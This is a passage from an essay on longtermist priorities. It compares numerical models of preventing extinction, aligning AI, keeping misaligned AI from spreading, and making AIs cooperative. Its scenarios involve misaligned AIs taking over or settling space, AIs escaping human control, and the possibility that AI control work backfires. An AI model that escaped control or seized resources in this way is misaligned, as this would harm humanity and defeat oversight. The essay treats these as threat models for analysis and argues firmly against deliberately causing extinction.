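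To estimate *f*, Finnveden supposed a one-third chance of ending up with fairly simple values, such as wanting there to be pleasure, which a third of evolved civilisations might share. In the other two-thirds of cases, Finnveden would have complex values shaped by human history and care about benefits to an alien civilisation 10% as much as benefits to ours. That gives (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 0.1), or about 18%. For *b*/*a*, Finnveden felt "pretty clueless" and guessed one third. The multiplier is then 1 + (0.82/0.18) × 1/3, or about 2.5. It raises the value of a unit of benefit to a random civilisation from 0.18 to about 0.45 units of benefit to our own.

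The table applies the formula to other inputs.

| Average overlap in values (*f*) | *b*/*a* = 0 | *b*/*a* = 0.1 | *b*/*a* = 1/3 | *b*/*a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 20 |
| 0.18 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |

Finnveden called the original numbers terrible, and suspected that more thought would give a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. A high multiplier can mislead, because it is highest for people who began by caring very little about aliens. With an overlap of 0.05 and a ratio of one third, the multiplier is 7.3, but a benefit to a random civilisation still counts only 0.37 times as much as a benefit to ours.

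The average overlap leaves out civilisations that care only about their own surroundings, since they have no reason to take part. It also leaves out civilisations run by misaligned AIs. Finnveden thinks including these AIs would at most double the value of helping distant civilisations, because such AIs are probably no more numerous than evolved civilisations and less likely to make choices that resemble ours.

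### What ECL would change

*Implications of ECL* concludes that work against extinction risks other than AI becomes slightly less important, because aliens who took the space would serve values we now have more reason to care about. Finnveden had earlier estimated that nobody else would ever reach about a third of that space. If there is also a one-third chance that intelligence fails to evolve again on Earth, about a tenth of the space would stay empty. Someone who went from ignoring other civilisations' values to caring about them as much as their own would then value preventing extinction only a tenth as much as before.

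Finnveden expects the value of preventing extinction to fall by less than half, since ECL probably wouldn't make alien values count more than half as much as ours. The model's inputs also give a fall of less than half. If others would take 90% of the space, and we value what they do with it at 0.18 of what we would achieve, preventing extinction saves 1 − (0.9 × 0.18) = 0.84 units. Raising the weight to 0.45 lowers this by 29%, to about 0.60. The calculation treats a new species from Earth as alien, although its values might be closer to ours.

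ECL also gives us a reason to prefer empty space to space controlled by a misaligned AI. Finnveden imagines a civilisation that moves resources from preventing extinction to preventing AI takeover, which lowers the risk of takeover by 0.1 percentage points and raises the risk of extinction by 0.1001 percentage points. The civilisation becomes slightly less likely to survive with its values intact, but in one future out of a thousand it leaves its neighbours empty space instead of a hostile or useless AI. If many civilisations made the same trade, each might gain more from the others' empty space than it lost.

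The larger change concerns how an AI treats others if it escapes its makers' control, which is *E*₂ in the formula. Finnveden wants developers to avoid giving AIs spiteful values or an unwillingness to compromise. Keeping an AI from making bad decisions early on might also help, for instance in a commitment race, where each side rushes to commit to a demand before the other does. If ECL makes distant civilisations' interests count 2.5 times as much, this work becomes 2.5 times as valuable to the extent that it benefits them. Oesterheld similarly suggests giving an AI backup goals that would make it a good trading partner even if the attempt to give it human values failed.

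It is harder to know which goals distant misaligned AIs would want ours to have, and Finnveden can't tell whether particular changes made for their sake would do good or harm. Agents may agree more about what to avoid. Suppose ten times as many agents share our idea of suffering as share our idea of a good future, but our choices are only half as much evidence about what the larger group does. On Finnveden's reasoning, preventing suffering then becomes five times as valuable relative to creating the future we want.

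### Whether our choices are evidence about anyone else's

Someone who accepts causal decision theory can reject the argument at the twin prisoner's dilemma. Our decisions have no causal effect on places we can never reach, so on this view the multiplier is exactly 1. They might still care about aliens for their own sake, and would still want Earth's AI to behave well towards any it met.

People who accept evidential reasoning have to estimate *b*/*a*, which nobody has a way to measure. Oesterheld points out that even a very weak link to each agent can matter if there are enough agents. If our cooperation made each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, we could expect ten million more of them to do so. But a large population also multiplies our influence on agents who share our values, and when we help others, we make the agents who share our values less likely to work directly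 for what we want. Finnveden's formula therefore includes the two kinds of influence only as a ratio. If we influence agents with other values a tenth as much as those who share ours, and the average overlap is 0.18, the multiplier is only about 1.5.

The ratio could be close to zero if the only agents whose choices resemble ours are near-copies of us. They would want almost exactly what we want, so cooperating with them would hardly change what we should do. Oesterheld doubts that the resemblance is limited to near-copies, because agents who reason the same way about decisions can have all kinds of goals. Finnveden cited one argument for strong correlations that supports acting as if our choices are linked to those of agents who aren't exact copies. A reader of Finnveden's model objected that such agents might still share our values, in which case we should just pursue those values as before.

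Our cooperation could also make some agents less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this would be rare, because learning that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated would normally raise your estimate of how many others do. This kind of negative link also can't be the norm in a large group, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing.

The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the research on these questions, but according to its *Overview* of the subject, they aren't currently a priority there.

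### Building an AI that others would accept

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) makes a broader case for considering what others want. He uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences or agreements that dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligent AIs, people running a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks this host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. Its members might share norms, either because advanced societies come to want similar things or because they predict each other's choices and adjust their own.

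Bostrom argues that if there are such norms, we have reason to build AI that respects them. Some of the reasons are selfish, since the host might treat us according to how we behave, and others are moral. For example, if everyone else in a train compartment wants the window open, you may have a duty not to shut it, even if you are strong enough to get your way.

The host would compare our region with and without a superintelligence, much as in the formula, but by its own standards. It would probably welcome a cooperative AI as a trading partner, and might prefer no AI to a quarrelsome one. It would have little to fear from an AI fully aligned with its wishes, because that AI would shut itself down if it concluded that the host wanted it not to exist.

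The host might not want us to solve alignment. Bostrom thinks a limited amount of resources can largely satisfy human values, since most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs usually try to acquire everything they can reach, and have different goals from one another, the host might prefer an AI with human values. But if alignment failures nearly always produced the same goal, and most of the host's members were themselves the results of such failures, they might prefer that we fail too.

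Bostrom tentatively infers that the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build superintelligence. In his example, a leading company that pauses for six months to check its safety mechanisms would have to resume when competitors caught up. If opponents of AI won a six-month global ban instead, support for it might harden and make it permanent. The host might be happy for us to take longer over alignment if there were little risk of stopping for good and the resulting AI was friendly to it.

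All this depends on guesses about beings we have never observed. The host's members might not agree on anything, or might not care what happens here. A rule might hold only because the strongest members impose it. Bostrom compares us to immigrants, who may have a moral reason to obey even laws they consider mildly harmful. That comparison doesn't cover cases where the host's norms permit something terrible, such as creating vast numbers of minds that suffer. He also expects a superintelligence to understand better than we do the selfish reasons for getting along with the host. An AI might therefore behave well towards powerful neighbours without our help, but it would have no selfish reason to spare weak ones if nobody powerful cared about them.

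Bostrom suggests that it might be technically easier to give an AI a goal that limited resources can fully satisfy than to align it with everything people want. Such a goal would be useful even if there were no host. If a single galaxy were enough to satisfy a misaligned AI's goal, other civilisations could settle the rest, and the AI would have less reason to threaten them. But a modest goal might not keep it there, for the reason Bostrom gave about AIs that accept the first good enough plan.

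## Comparing four kinds of work with numbers

In the 2025 essay *Longtermist Implications of the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, Riché put these estimates into a small model that compares the long-run value of preventing extinction, aligning AI, and keeping a misaligned AI from spreading. The model covers only what happens to space, so it leaves out the reasons people alive today have to want all three.

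There are three possible outcomes for a region of space. If an aligned AI from Earth settles it, the region is worth 1. If a misaligned AI settles it, the region is worth 0. If nothing from Earth arrives, others take most of it and produce a value of *C*, which is *rO* in the earlier formula. If *S* is the chance that an AI from Earth spreads, and *q* is the chance of alignment as before, the expected value is

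*Sq* + (1 − *S*)*C*

Riché sets *C* at 75% of the average value that Earth's AI would produce, or 0.75*q*, using the ratio from the comparison with other civilisations. Riché then holds *C* fixed because better alignment research on Earth does not help aliens.

### Deriving the four values

In Riché's optimistic case, AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. Every aligned AI spreads, but only half of the misaligned ones do. So an aligned AI spreads in 50% of futures, a misaligned AI spreads in 25%, and nothing spreads in the other 25%. *S* is therefore 0.75, and *q* is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. *C* is their product, 0.5.

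Preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war raises *S* without changing *q*. Each unit of probability this moves from "nothing spreads" to "something spreads" gains *q* and loses *C*, so its value is *q* − *C*, or about 0.17.

Riché uses "Plan B" to mean work that tries to improve the future in case alignment fails. It aims partly to make a misaligned AI less likely to spread. For example, developers might train early AIs to dislike settling space, and later remove that preference from an AI that reliably accepted correction. Moving one unit of probability from "a misaligned AI spreads" to "nothing spreads" replaces a value of 0 with *C*, a gain of 0.5.

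Alignment work can turn a misaligned AI that would have spread into an aligned one, which raises the value of the outcome from 0 to 1. But Riché thinks AI safety researchers mostly try to raise the chance that an aligned AI both exists and spreads. That chance is *S* × *q*, so they can raise it by making either alignment or spreading more likely. Riché assumes their work is split evenly between the two and averages the values, 1 and *q* − *C*, to get about 0.58.

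The pessimistic case lowers the chance of alignment to 1% and keeps the other inputs the same. A misaligned AI then spreads in 49.5% of futures and an aligned one in 1%, so *q* is about 0.02 and *C* is about 0.015.

| Kind of work | Value per unit of probability | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from causes other than AI | *q* − *C* | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Stopping a misaligned AI from spreading (Plan B) | *C* | 0.50 | 0.015 |
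| Making the AI that spreads likelier to be aligned | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half alignment, half making spreading likelier | (*q* − *C* + 1)/2 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Neither case includes a pandemic, because the only outcome in which nothing spreads from Earth is a misaligned AI staying there. We can add one by supposing that humanity might die out before it builds advanced AI. In the optimistic case, a world saved from extinction is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 if humanity dies out. Each unit of extinction risk removed is therefore worth 0.125. This is lower than the table's 0.17, which is the value per unit of spreading, because a quarter of the saved worlds never send anything into space.

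### Allowing for how hard each probability is to move

How hard it is to gain a percentage point depends on the starting probability. The effort that would raise alignment's chance of success from 50% to 60% probably wouldn't raise it from 1% to 11%. Riché therefore assumes that equal efforts multiply the odds by equal amounts. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the same effort would raise a 1% chance to only about 1.5%. To reflect this, the calculation multiplies each value by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the work tries to change. This factor is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.02 when *p* is 2%.

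The adjusted results are below. The columns with a ratio of 0 show what each kind of work would be worth if the space otherwise stayed empty.

| Kind of work | Optimistic, ratio 0 | Optimistic, ratio 0.75 | Pessimistic, ratio 0 | Pessimistic, ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from causes other than AI | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Plan B | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
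| Making the AI that spreads likelier to be aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Half alignment, half making spreading likelier | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

Alignment ranks first in every column. Preventing extinction loses three-quarters of its value once others can take the space. The value of Plan B rises from zero to about half that of alignment in the optimistic case.

However, the adjustment wrongly treats two uncertain outcomes as certain. The figure for Plan B assumes that the AI will be misaligned, but the chance of that is only 50% in the optimistic case. The figure for alignment assumes that the AI will spread, but the chance of that is 75%. If we correct both, preventing extinction stays at 0.03, Plan B falls to 0.06 and alignment falls to 0.17. In the pessimistic case, the corrected values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.010. The ranking stays the same, but Plan B is now worth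 three-eighths as much as alignment in both cases, so its value relative to alignment doesn't depend on how optimistic someone is about alignment.

The value of preventing extinction also depends on how likely spreading is already. At the symposium Tremlett hosted, Fin Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth, including AI, dies out this century at much less than 1%. MacAskill gave a 1–5% chance that we pass a point after which such an extinction is unavoidable. If *S* were 0.98 and *q* were unchanged, the adjusted value of preventing extinction in the optimistic case would fall from 0.03 to 0.003. But intelligence can survive without spreading. Riché doubts that *S* is close to one, partly because AIs might become able to destroy humanity before they can run an economy alone. Wars between AIs might also be too fast for the AIs to think, so that they fight far less capably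 than they otherwise could.

The adjustment also doesn't account for how much money each kind of work already receives. By Riché's count, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave 4.0% of its 2024 grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI. MacAskill expects public spending on extinction risks to grow as the dangers become obvious, but sees almost no interest in making a misaligned AI's future somewhat better. If so, the first people to try Plan B may find easier opportunities than the next person to join a large field, though they may also find that nothing works.

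### What the signs depend on

Since *C* is 0.75*q*, the value of preventing extinction is 0.25*q*, which is positive however unlikely alignment is. It stays positive as long as others would get less value from the region than Earth's AI would on average. MacAskill suggested that the possibility of others could cut the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed. In the model, the value is cut by a factor of four when *C*/*q* is 0.75 and by a factor of ten when it is 0.9. The cut has no mathematical limit, because the value reaches zero when *C*/*q* is 1. Riché would expect a larger cut if, for instance, it turned out that intelligent life can arise around red dwarfs.

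Making a misaligned AI more likely to spread, by contrast, replaces *C* with 0, which is a loss whenever others would do any good with the space.

The result for extinction depends on the assumption that others align their AI about as often as we do, which is easy to miss because it is built into the ratio. In the next table, their chance of alignment can differ from ours, but they would still take and use space 75% as well as Earth's civilisation if the two chances were equal.

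| Others' chance of alignment | Value of Plan B (*C*) | Value of preventing extinction if Earth's chance is 67% | Value of preventing extinction if Earth's chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.015 | 0.65 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.48 |
| 100% | 0.75 | −0.08 | −0.73 |

Preventing extinction looks harmful when others' chance of success is more than a third higher than ours. An optimist about Earth would have to think that others succeed at least 89% of the time to reach that conclusion, while a pessimist would have to think they succeed at least 2.7% of the time.

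Pessimists therefore have to say why they expect alignment to fail. If no method can reliably give a powerful mind the right goals, aliens face the same problem, and *C* is tiny. If alignment fails because our companies are in a reckless race, a more patient species might do much better. Two pessimists with these different reasons could both give alignment on Earth a 1% chance and still disagree about whether preventing a pandemic improves the long-run future.

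Even aliens who succeed at alignment might use space badly by our standards. Soares's 2022 essay, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, estimates how good the future would be if aliens had the help of superintelligent AI. It gives about a 46% chance of a future that is at least pretty good, 49% of a middling one and 5% of a mildly bad one. The 46% includes about 1% for the best category, which gets nearly all the probability in Soares's estimate for humans with such help.

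Suppose the best futures are worth 1, the next best 0.5, pretty good ones 0.1, middling ones 0 and mildly bad ones −0.1 (these values are invented). Weighted by these odds, the average is about 0.05, which gives us *O*. If aliens align their AI as often as we do in the optimistic case and would take 84% of the space, *C* is 0.03. Preventing extinction is then worth 0.64 and Plan B 0.03, which reverses Riché's ranking.

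The value of a misaligned AI, *M*, also matters. If it isn't zero, Plan B is worth *C* − *M*. Christiano guesses that *M* is about 0.25. If misaligned AIs built by aliens are worth the same, *C* rises to 0.56 in the optimistic case and Plan B is worth 0.31. In the pessimistic case, Earth's AI would produce 0.26 on average and others would produce 0.20, so Plan B is worth −0.05. Stopping a misaligned AI from spreading would then do slight harm, because the others who took the space would probably have a misaligned AI too and would leave some of it empty.

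Riché also speculates that some AI safety work could be harmful in the long run. The main candidates are work against the misuse of AI, campaigns to pause AI, and AI control, which means measures that stop an AI from doing damage even if it is misaligned. An early AI that escaped control might be strong enough to kill everyone but too weak to settle space. Preventing that disaster saves every person alive, but it may also give a world that is bad at alignment more time to build an AI that can settle space.

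Suppose that, in the optimistic case, control measures rescue ten percentage points of futures in which nothing would have spread. Because these are unusually careless worlds, only three of the ten points lead to an aligned AI that spreads, and the other seven lead to a misaligned one that spreads. The chance that an aligned AI spreads rises from 50% to 53%, but the expected value falls from 0.625 to 0.53 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.605. Riché considers such a reversal unlikely. In this example, control measures would raise the expected value if more than half of the rescued futures led to an aligned AI. They also give researchers time to improve alignment.

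### Two calculations that both give three

Plan B is three times as valuable as preventing extinction in Riché's unadjusted results. The forum commenter who used Finnveden's 70% figure coincidentally also got a ratio of about three for preventing a misaligned AI.

In the commenter's comparison, preventing the misaligned AI means humans get the space instead, whereas Plan B only leaves it to others. Plan B's factor of three comes from dividing 0.75 by 0.25. The closest match in Riché's model to the commenter's case is turning a misaligned AI into an aligned one, which is worth six times as much as preventing extinction. Riché's factor is larger than the commenter's mainly because the commenter assumed that surviving humans would use space well, whereas survivors in Riché's model have a one-in-three chance of sending out a misaligned AI if they send out anything.

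The commenter noted that the estimate depends on the value of aliens and of the AI. If aliens did half as much good as humans, extinction would lose 65% of the value instead of 30%, and preventing the AI would be only 1.5 times as good as preventing extinction. If instead the AI did half as much harm as humans would do good, preventing it would be 5 times as good.

None of these factors determines how to divide a budget. If lowering the risk of a misaligned AI by one percentage point does three times as much good as lowering the risk of extinction by the same amount, but costs five times as much, the money does more good preventing extinction.

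### Making AIs cooperate instead

Riché's model treats all misaligned AIs alike. *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto, 2024), which builds mostly on unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook, instead asks how well an AI deals with others. Each AI either shares our values or doesn't, and is either cooperative or not. The future is worth *B* if bargaining goes as well as possible for agents with our values, and *W* if it goes as badly as possible. If a share *b* of encounters ends in at least a minimally cooperative deal, the expected value is

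*bB* + (1 − *b*)*W*

With invented values of 100 for *B* and 20 for *W*, increasing *b* from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the value of the future from 60 to 68 without changing any AI's goals.

Soto compares alignment with two kinds of cooperation work, one for an AI that shares our values and one for an AI that doesn't. If an AI is equally likely to meet agents with any values, the formulas favor cooperation work on whichever kind of AI is more likely to exist. Suppose there is a 30% chance of alignment, and the same effort could make either kind of AI ten percentage points more likely to cooperate. Working on the aligned kind adds a cooperative AI in 3% of futures, and working on the misaligned kind adds one in 7%. The advantage shrinks if AIs mostly deal with others that share their values, perhaps because similar minds communicate more easily.

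In a follow-up post, Soto added the idea that our choices are evidence about what other civilisations choose. Like Riché, Soto assumed that alignment is about equally hard for everyone. Civilisations have limited effort, so each unit of evidence that they choose one kind of work counts as half a unit against each of the other two. Weak evidence of this sort didn't overwhelm the other inputs, but it often determined which kind of work ranked highest.

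With more complex versions of the model, Soto found that cooperation work could compete with alignment for anyone even moderately uncertain about the inputs. Strong opinions about how AIs acquire their values could change the result drastically. Cooperation work depends most on *B*, *W* and *b*, which Soto considered the least grounded inputs. The model also assumes that each extra hour of research is worth the same, which is untrue of a technique that is useless until finished.

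Cooperation work suggests a broader version of Plan B, in which developers try both to improve a misaligned AI's values and to keep it from spreading beyond Earth. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* proposes giving AIs values that would be good to have even if people lost control, such as treating aliens well. Some of these values might be about as easy to train as obedience. Developers could try many at once and hope that the AI keeps one. In Riché's calculation, this work would raise the value of a misaligned AI above 0 instead of replacing that value with *C*. It would be better where *C* is small, as in the pessimistic case.

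### Mistakes that change the answer

People often count an AI takeover as if it left space empty, and the symposium shows how easily this happens. Its debate question was about the extinction of "earth-originating intelligent life", which MacAskill took to include AI. On that reading, a takeover isn't extinction, and most alignment research improves the future instead of preventing extinction. Riché counted takeovers the same way. But Tremlett, who wrote the question, wanted a world with no humans and many unconscious AIs to count as extinction. Although that makes sense if we only ask whether anyone is left to enjoy the future, it is misleading if we also care about other civilisations, because unconscious machines can keep them out.

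In Riché's optimistic case, assuming that no misaligned AI spreads would raise the expected value from 0.625 to 0.75 and make Plan B look pointless. MacAskill's list of four activities has a related gap, because it doesn't cover keeping a misaligned AI from spreading. The four are making sure there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human-controlled futures more likely. Preventing that spread works against the first activity. MacAskill said that the list was incomplete.

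Another mistake is to set *O* without considering how aliens would fare with their own AI. At the symposium, Tyler John asked whether releasing a misaligned AI was much the same as letting another civilisation take over. Riché replied that another civilisation might still align its AI, whereas with a misaligned AI, alignment has already failed. The opposite error is to assume that aliens always align their AI. In the optimistic case, this assumption raises *C* from 0.5 to 0.75 and makes preventing extinction appear harmful. One way to catch the error is to check whether the calculation includes a chance of losing control of AI for Earth but not for aliens.

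The mistake of comparing unequal efforts is harder to spot. John offered a toy example with a 90% chance of doom and a best future 1,000 times as good as the default one. He said that preventing extinction would multiply the expected value of the world by 10 and securing the best future would multiply it by 100, so extinction work would have to be 10 times as tractable to be worth choosing. But the two multipliers start from different values. If the default future is worth 1, the expected value of the world starts at 0.1. Preventing extinction raises it to 1, and securing the best future raises it to 100, which is 1,000 times the starting value. The gains are 0.9 and 99.9, so extinction work would have to be about 110 times as tractable, not 10. Even with the arithmetic corrected, the example compares two complete successes that nobody can achieve.

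Finally, people can treat guesses as measurements. Riché gave an 80% range of 0.25 to 2 for how much value others would produce per unit of resources, relative to Earth's civilisation. With a replacement share of 0.84 and the optimistic case's *q*, that range puts the value of preventing extinction anywhere from 0.53 to −0.45. Reporting only 0.17 makes the value look much more certain than it is.

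An expected value should use the average of such a range, which may differ from the middle value. Suppose others are equally likely to do 0.25, 1 or 2 times as well as we would. Preventing extinction is then worth 0.11 if we use the middle value of 1, but 0.06 if we use the average of 1.08.

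## What to do when the sign is uncertain

If we can't tell whether settling space would be good, we could leave the decision to future people who know more. They could study the question for centuries and then choose to stay on Earth, whereas extinction would take that choice away. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value."

### Letting survivors decide

Leaving the decision to survivors is valuable only if they would decide better than we can. They would need better values, a better idea of what settlement would be like, or more willingness to act on moral reasons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future people to know more than we do, but think they would have to pass a fairly high threshold on all three before they would refrain from settling space. Staying on Earth could mean giving up enormous wealth. Everyone would also have to comply, because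 a single group could start the settlement by launching self-copying probes.

The people most likely to refrain from settling space are also the people who would settle it fairly well. Most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, which would not stop for our reasons. Suppose there is a 40% chance that wise people are in charge and settlement would be worth 1, a 20% chance that they are in charge and it would be worth −0.2, and a 40% chance that a misaligned AI is in charge and it would be worth −1. If settlement always goes ahead, the expected value is −0.04. The wise people would stay on Earth in the second case, which raises the expected value to zero, so the option to refrain is worth 0.04. If someone could also stop the AI, the option would be worth 0.44.

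Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model gave an option value of 0.07 when the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. If that value follows a bell curve centred on zero, the ability to veto every bad future would be worth about 0.22, roughly three times their estimate. An option worth 0.07 would change the verdict for someone who valued settlement at −0.05, but not for someone who valued it at −0.3.

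The option is worth even less to someone who is sure of an unusual moral view. They expect no moral discovery to change their mind, so in their view survivors could judge better than they do only by learning new facts. Staying at home might also leave the region to another civilisation. If that civilisation were cruel, wise survivors might settle the region even though they disliked the likely result of settling it.

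### What real projects change

Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine a button that lowers the risk of extinction and does nothing else. Biosecurity, which aims to prevent pandemics and limit their damage, may be the closest real equivalent. At the symposium Tremlett hosted, Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the main way intelligent life from Earth could die out, because it could kill every human and he doubts that another species would replace us.

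Even so, a pandemic is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. The survivors might have worse values, and scarcity or war might push them into an arms race to build AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing such catastrophes has about half the long-run impact of preventing extinction. That would be true if, for instance, catastrophes were ten times as likely as extinction and each reduced the future's value by 5%.

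This side effect matters more once we allow for other civilisations. Suppose preventing extinction would be worth 1 if space otherwise stayed empty, and preventing the accompanying catastrophes would be worth 0.5. If other civilisations would replace three-quarters of the value lost to extinction, as Riché assumes, the 1 falls to 0.25. The 0.5 stays the same, because Earth's AI takes the space with or without a catastrophe, and the catastrophe only makes that AI worse. The total falls by half, from 1.5 to 0.75, while the value of preventing extinction alone falls by three-quarters. But the 0.5 depends on present social progress being unusually good and easy to lose, which people dispute.

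Preventing nuclear war probably affects what kind of AI spreads from Earth more than whether any AI spreads. Suppose that in peacetime an AI is certain to spread and has a 67% chance of being aligned. A nuclear war has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and otherwise the survivors eventually build an AI with only a 40% chance of being aligned. If an aligned AI is worth 1, a misaligned one is worth 0, and others would produce 0.5 in our absence, then peace is worth 0.67 and war about 0.41, so preventing the war gains about 0.26. If the war had no effect on alignment, preventing it would gain less than 0.01.

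Shelters that saved a few people from such a war would do slight harm in this example, because they would replace others' 0.5 with the survivors' 0.4, though they would still save the people inside. Agreements that prevent the war, such as limits on nuclear weapons, avoid this problem and may also make it easier for rivals to cooperate on AI later. Preventing a future war with worse weapons could have a larger effect on survival. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that most of the risk of losing all intelligence from Earth comes from future war.

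Alignment research mainly improves what spreads. It also saves lives by making an AI takeover less likely, and it makes spreading more likely if aligned AIs settle space more often than misaligned ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even the most sceptical view they consider would probably favour alignment research, because a misaligned AI would settle space too. The effect of this research on cooperation depends on who controls the AI. Matrice Jacobine, a contributor to the discussion thread, thought alignment was proving easy but feared that governments or companies would use AI to lock humanity into a dystopia. If better methods raised the chance of alignment from 0.5 to 0.8 but dictators used them to halve the value of an aligned future, the expected value would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

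Slowing AI development gives researchers more time, but it leaves humanity exposed to pandemics and war for longer before AI can help. Greg Colbourn, who advocates a global pause, told Tremlett's symposium that misaligned superintelligence had about a 90% chance of wiping out the biosphere this century without a well-enforced moratorium. Someone with a far lower estimate might still want a delay. Suppose that waiting ten years adds one percentage point of extinction risk and raises the chance of alignment from 50% to 55%. If others would produce a value of 0.375 in our absence, the extra risk lowers expected value by only about 0.002, while the better odds of alignment raise it by 0.05.

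The same delay would lose about 0.05 if it lowered the chance of alignment to 45%, which could happen if only the careful developers slowed down and a reckless one took the lead. A delay could also become permanent, as Bostrom worried. A global pause would be harder to achieve than a pause by one company because rivals would have to agree to it and check on each other, but it could leave them better able to manage later dangers together.

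### Why pessimists shouldn't try to cause extinction

John Salter wrote in Tremlett's discussion thread that the far future, on its current path, looked worse than nothing, so reducing extinction risk would only multiply the harm. Colbourn asked why, on that view, people shouldn't work to increase the risk. Salter answered that increasing it would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people.

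The rule against killing is reason enough not to cause human extinction. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people who want to go on living, and the supposed benefit is preventing the suffering of beings who may never exist. Most moral views forbid killing innocent people even when the killer expects to prevent a larger harm. Estimates of what happens in distant galaxies leave out people alive today because they are comparatively few, but their small number doesn't cancel what we owe them.

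Someone who thought extinction would be good should also doubt their own reasoning. They would have to be right that suffering outweighs the good in the future, that settlers would cause a great deal of it, that nobody worse would take their place, and that all this could justify killing. If they were 80% sure of each claim and the four were independent, the chance of all four being true would be only 41%, and extinction would leave nobody to correct a mistake.

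The danger grows when many people could act alone. If a thousand people each had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that extinction was good, at least one of them would almost certainly make the mistake. A rule that nobody may act on such a conclusion protects against this, even if each person trusts their own judgement.

Cooperation is another reason not to threaten humanity's survival. Nearly everyone wants it and would rightly resist anyone who put it at risk. Such threats would also discredit the many people who work peacefully to reduce suffering. As Tomasik argued, they can gain more by accepting space settlement in return for safeguards than by fighting it. For anyone who treats their own choices as evidence about the choices of others far away, attacking people with different values is also evidence that others are attacking people who share their values.

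Finally, an attempt to cause extinction would be much more likely to cause a catastrophe that humanity survives. Ana valued settlement from Earth at −20, and extinction at −11.5 when there was a 30% chance that others would come. Suppose an attempt had a one-in-twenty chance of causing extinction and otherwise left a damaged, warlike civilisation whose future she valued at −25. The expected value would be about −24, which is worse by her own standards than the −20 for settlement, even before she counted anyone the attempt killed.

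These rules don't require pessimists to help prevent extinction. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, replied to Salter that pessimists could follow them while openly arguing that such work does harm and persuading others to do something else.

### What people with opposed values can support

Colbourn thought it would be odd if doing nothing were the best course with so much at stake. But pessimists have other options, many of which would also appeal to optimists. The two people in the earlier example both expect 20 units of happiness and 1 of suffering from a settled galaxy. The optimist values it at 19, and the pessimist, who counts suffering 30 times as much, at −10. If the optimist makes settlement one percentage point more likely and the pessimist makes it one percentage point less likely, their efforts cancel out. If each of them instead removes 0.1 units of expected suffering,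 the total reduction of 0.2 is worth 0.2 to the optimist and 6 to the pessimist.

If nobody opposed them, optimists would still gain more by promoting settlement (0.19) than by removing 0.1 units of suffering. Pessimists may therefore have to offer something in return, such as help with alignment or not campaigning against settlement.

Work on s-risks includes research on the worst ways AI could fail and efforts to get people to care about a wider range of beings. Protecting digital minds would also serve both sides, since optimists want those minds to be happy and pessimists want them not to suffer. The two sides may find it easiest to agree on preventing conflict between AIs. In the example, a war that destroyed a tenth of the happiness and doubled the suffering would make the outcome 3 units worse for the optimist and 32 units worse for the pessimist.

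Whether optimists and pessimists can agree on alignment work depends on what happens to everyone except the people an AI serves. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, chose this topic for a debate in March 2026. According to *Help me refine the Forum's choice debate topic*, the question was whether a world where AI goes well for humans would by default go well for other sentient beings. A pessimist who thinks it wouldn't, or who fears an AI that is almost aligned, might support only some kinds of alignment work. Both sides would more easily accept research on making AI fail safely than research that only makes it obey.

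An AI could also help people with opposed values make a deal. A contributor to the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* wanted someone to build a "bargain solver", which would give everyone as much of what they want as possible, taking into account how strongly they want it. The contributor argued that existing attempts to align AI democratically mostly use the written conclusions of citizens' assemblies, which leave out how strongly people want things. If one group wants more happy lives and another mainly wants to prevent torture, a majority vote might give one of them nothing, while a bargain could give the first group most of the galaxies and the second a strict ban on torture.

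### The 2025 debate about priorities

During the EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week, from 17 to 23 March 2025, the organisers asked whether the next available person or donor would do more good by making our extinction less likely or by making the future better if we survive. Readers voted on a scale from disagreement to agreement and explained their choices. The round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as an image.

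A tally would be hard to interpret anyway, because voters disagreed about whether an AI takeover counted as extinction. The written definition implied that it didn't, as long as the AI survived. William Kiely ignored that definition and voted for extinction work, while Cotton-Barratt followed it and voted the other way. MacAskill had predicted that few people who understood the question would vote for extinction work.

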